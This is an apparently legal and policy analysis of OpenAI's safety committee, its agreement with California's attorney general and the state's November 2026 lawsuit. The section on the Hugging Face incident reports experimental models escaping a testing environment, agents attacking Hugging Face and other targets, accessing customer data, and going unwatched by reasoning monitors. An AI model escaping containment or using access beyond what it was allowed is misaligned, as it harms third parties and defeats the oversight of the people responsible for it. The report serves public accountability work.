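The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is its chair Zico Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's account is better evidence than most hospital boards in this field have produced. CharterCARE's local directors, for example, had a veto over 24 decisions and hardly used their rights. But the account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A two-day delay to finish a test would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay over a risk the company wanted to accept.

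The dates of the two requests also matter legally, because the SSC's right of approval must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. If the requests came before October 2025, they help to define that practice. If they came afterwards, they show the committee using the powers OpenAI promised to preserve. Kolter described requests, not orders, and the company agreed each time, so it is still unknown what would happen if it refused.

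### Christiano and the other new directors

OpenAI appointed Christiano seven weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who did not sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", and suggested that the appointment was public relations after the July incident. The incident may well have influenced the timing. But the deadline, which anyone could check, still led OpenAI to appoint a director with a background in AI safety, roughly as the attorneys general intended.

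In July the Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince to its board. Both also joined the PBC's board, which raised the number of shared directors from seven to nine. The Foundation still complied with paragraph 14.

Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors in early September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the MOU, when Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. A stake in a supplier does not in itself breach the MOU. An enforcer would need to know whether the three took part in the decision and what OpenAI's conflict of interest policy required. OpenAI has not published the details of that policy.

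### Staff for the committee, and the annual report

The SSC is made up of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, mainly for grantmaking and general operations. As of September it had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as evidence that OpenAI has lost sight of the Foundation's oversight role. That may read too much into his answer, because he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, but the answer does fit the pattern of hiring.

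The Foundation can afford to hire specialists. It planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, and one percent of that would pay for twenty specialists at $500,000 each. The PBC must also supply reasonable resources, but if the Foundation has never asked for any, the PBC may not have breached paragraph 13, and the Foundation's directors would be responsible for the failure. Bonta should therefore first ask what the SSC requested.

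The first annual report on the mission was due by about 28 October 2026, if the year runs from closing. Not For Private Gain found none by early September. An enforcer's first step is to check whether one has appeared since, because a missing report would be the easiest breach of the agreement to prove. OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" allows a report at any time in 2026, but that argument would no longer work after 31 December.

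The MOU does not specify what the report must contain, so a report could be on time and still be of little use. The coalition asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, including how it defines safety and security decisions, when the SSC delayed a model, what staff it has, and how it learned about safety incidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI realized its models were responsible about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity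 failures* (2026).

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. In May they noticed agents communicating with each other but did not understand why it mattered. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

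These were plainly safety and security decisions, even on a narrow reading of the MOU, but it is much less clear that any director made them. Paragraph 8 restricts what directors may consider, so it does little to stop an engineer from keeping a test running to save time. If the warnings never reached the SSC, the problem was that it lacked information, not that a director put revenue first.

| | OpenAI has acknowledged | California alleges | Not public |
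|---|---|---|---|
| The tests | Its models got past the controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Who approved the tests, and whether the SSC reviewed them |
| The warnings | Staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July | OpenAI ignored or missed them and put growth ahead of safety | Whether anyone told the SSC or either board |
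| The monitoring | One kind of monitor was not running | OpenAI misled the public by promising constant oversight | Whether directors knew about the gap |
| Other incidents | Its agents caused several others | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but disclosed only 27 cases | Details of the rest |

OpenAI said in July that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee's role before then is unknown. Kolter's testimony does not clarify that role, because he gave it about two months before the attack.

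In August OpenAI paused a significant part of its work on Astra, a new model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities, until it could improve security. It published a technical report on the incident on 26 August and restarted its largest training run two days later. The SSC's role covers model development as well as release, so the attorneys general should also ask whether the committee reviewed the restart and what information it saw. The answer would help settle what the committee's right of approval covers.

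OpenAI's own safety rules were also out of date. In its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year. In September 2026 the current version still dated from April 2025 and did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework. A committee with a few staff could take on tasks like keeping it current.

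### What the states did

Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. They demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). None of these states had an agreement with OpenAI like California's, so they relied on the threat of a lawsuit.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Delaware has also issued a subpoena, and its inquiry could be the better place to examine the SSC because Delaware has clearer authority over the Foundation's directors.

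Bonta sued on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing his investigation, in which it handed over little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted messages. He wants the court to order OpenAI to end these practices, remove the danger, pay penalties and restitution, and give up any profits it made from the violations.

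### Why general law may have been easier

The complaint's caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, and the California Attorney General opens with OpenAI's conduct toward the public, not its duties as a charity. The case therefore does not appear to depend on the MOU. An argument based on charity law is still possible, because the Foundation is a defendant and the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff bring in violations of other laws.

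Bonta has not publicly explained this choice, but there are good reasons for it:

- He can sue the PBC directly. The MOU binds only the Foundation.
- He can compare OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what it did. He does not have to prove what directors were thinking, as he would under paragraph 8.
- The judge does not have to decide what counts as a safety and security issue or what the SSC's undisclosed contract means.
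- The law provides penalties and restitution, while the MOU fixes no payment for a breach.

A case based on the directors' duties would have been harder but not hopeless. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, because he had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI has a safety committee, so an attorney general would probably have to show that the committee did little monitoring or ignored clear warnings. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether either is true.

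The law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March. The total could be far higher if the judge counted each user OpenAI misled as a separate violation. California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published framework. But the framework OpenAI wrote for that law deals mostly with released models, so it may not cover these tests.

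The court orders could matter much more than the penalties. A judge could require isolated test environments, working monitors and prompt disclosure of incidents, and could punish disobedience as contempt. The suit also lets Bonta demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which the MOU does not.

Public nuisance is the riskier claim. It concerns rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face is a single company that can sue for itself. Bonta answers that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including a foreign government's health database, and that similar tests threaten anyone with a computer on the internet. A judge may accept this argument more readily as grounds for an order against future tests than for awarding money over past ones.

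The main drawback is that California could win without learning whether the SSC works. A judge might order better monitoring of tests and never ask why the committee had not required it. The MOU does not rule out a broader case, and it requires disputes to be heard in the same San Francisco court. If documents from the suit show that the PBC bypassed the SSC, the attorney general could ask to add a claim under the MOU.

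### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. He said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

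The first point has some merit. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems or written instructions to control the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A judge may hesitate to call one company's practice unfair if it is normal in the industry.

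But Anthropic and Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not promise a safety committee in order to convert from a charity, so the argument would be much weaker in a case under the MOU. It also does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from the state. OpenAI's published reports are unusually detailed about the attack itself, but they would be more useful to an enforcer if they described what the company told its directors.

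### The planned share offering

OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has urged Bonta to revisit the MOU before then, according to the Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition.

A public offering could weaken the Foundation's position even if its Class N shares stay the same. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. If every share carries one vote, removing a PBC director against the Foundation's wishes would now take about 86% of the other shareholders' votes, down from 90% at closing. Selling new shares to the public would lower that percentage further, but this would weaken the Foundation's control gradually, not end it.

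The offering may also answer some of the open questions. American companies that sell shares to the public must file their charter and any important contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. OpenAI would probably have to publish the contract that gives the SSC its right of approval, perhaps with some redactions. Investors could sue over misleading statements in the prospectus, so OpenAI is likely to describe the SSC's powers more carefully there than in a press release.

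Bonta also has more leverage before the offering than he is likely to have after it. OpenAI will not want to go public while facing a lawsuit that could take its profits and limit how it tests models. In a settlement, Bonta could ask the PBC to sign the MOU itself, give the SSC a budget and staff, and record each of the committee's decisions. If a judge entered those terms as a consent decree, California could enforce them directly against the PBC, which builds the models.
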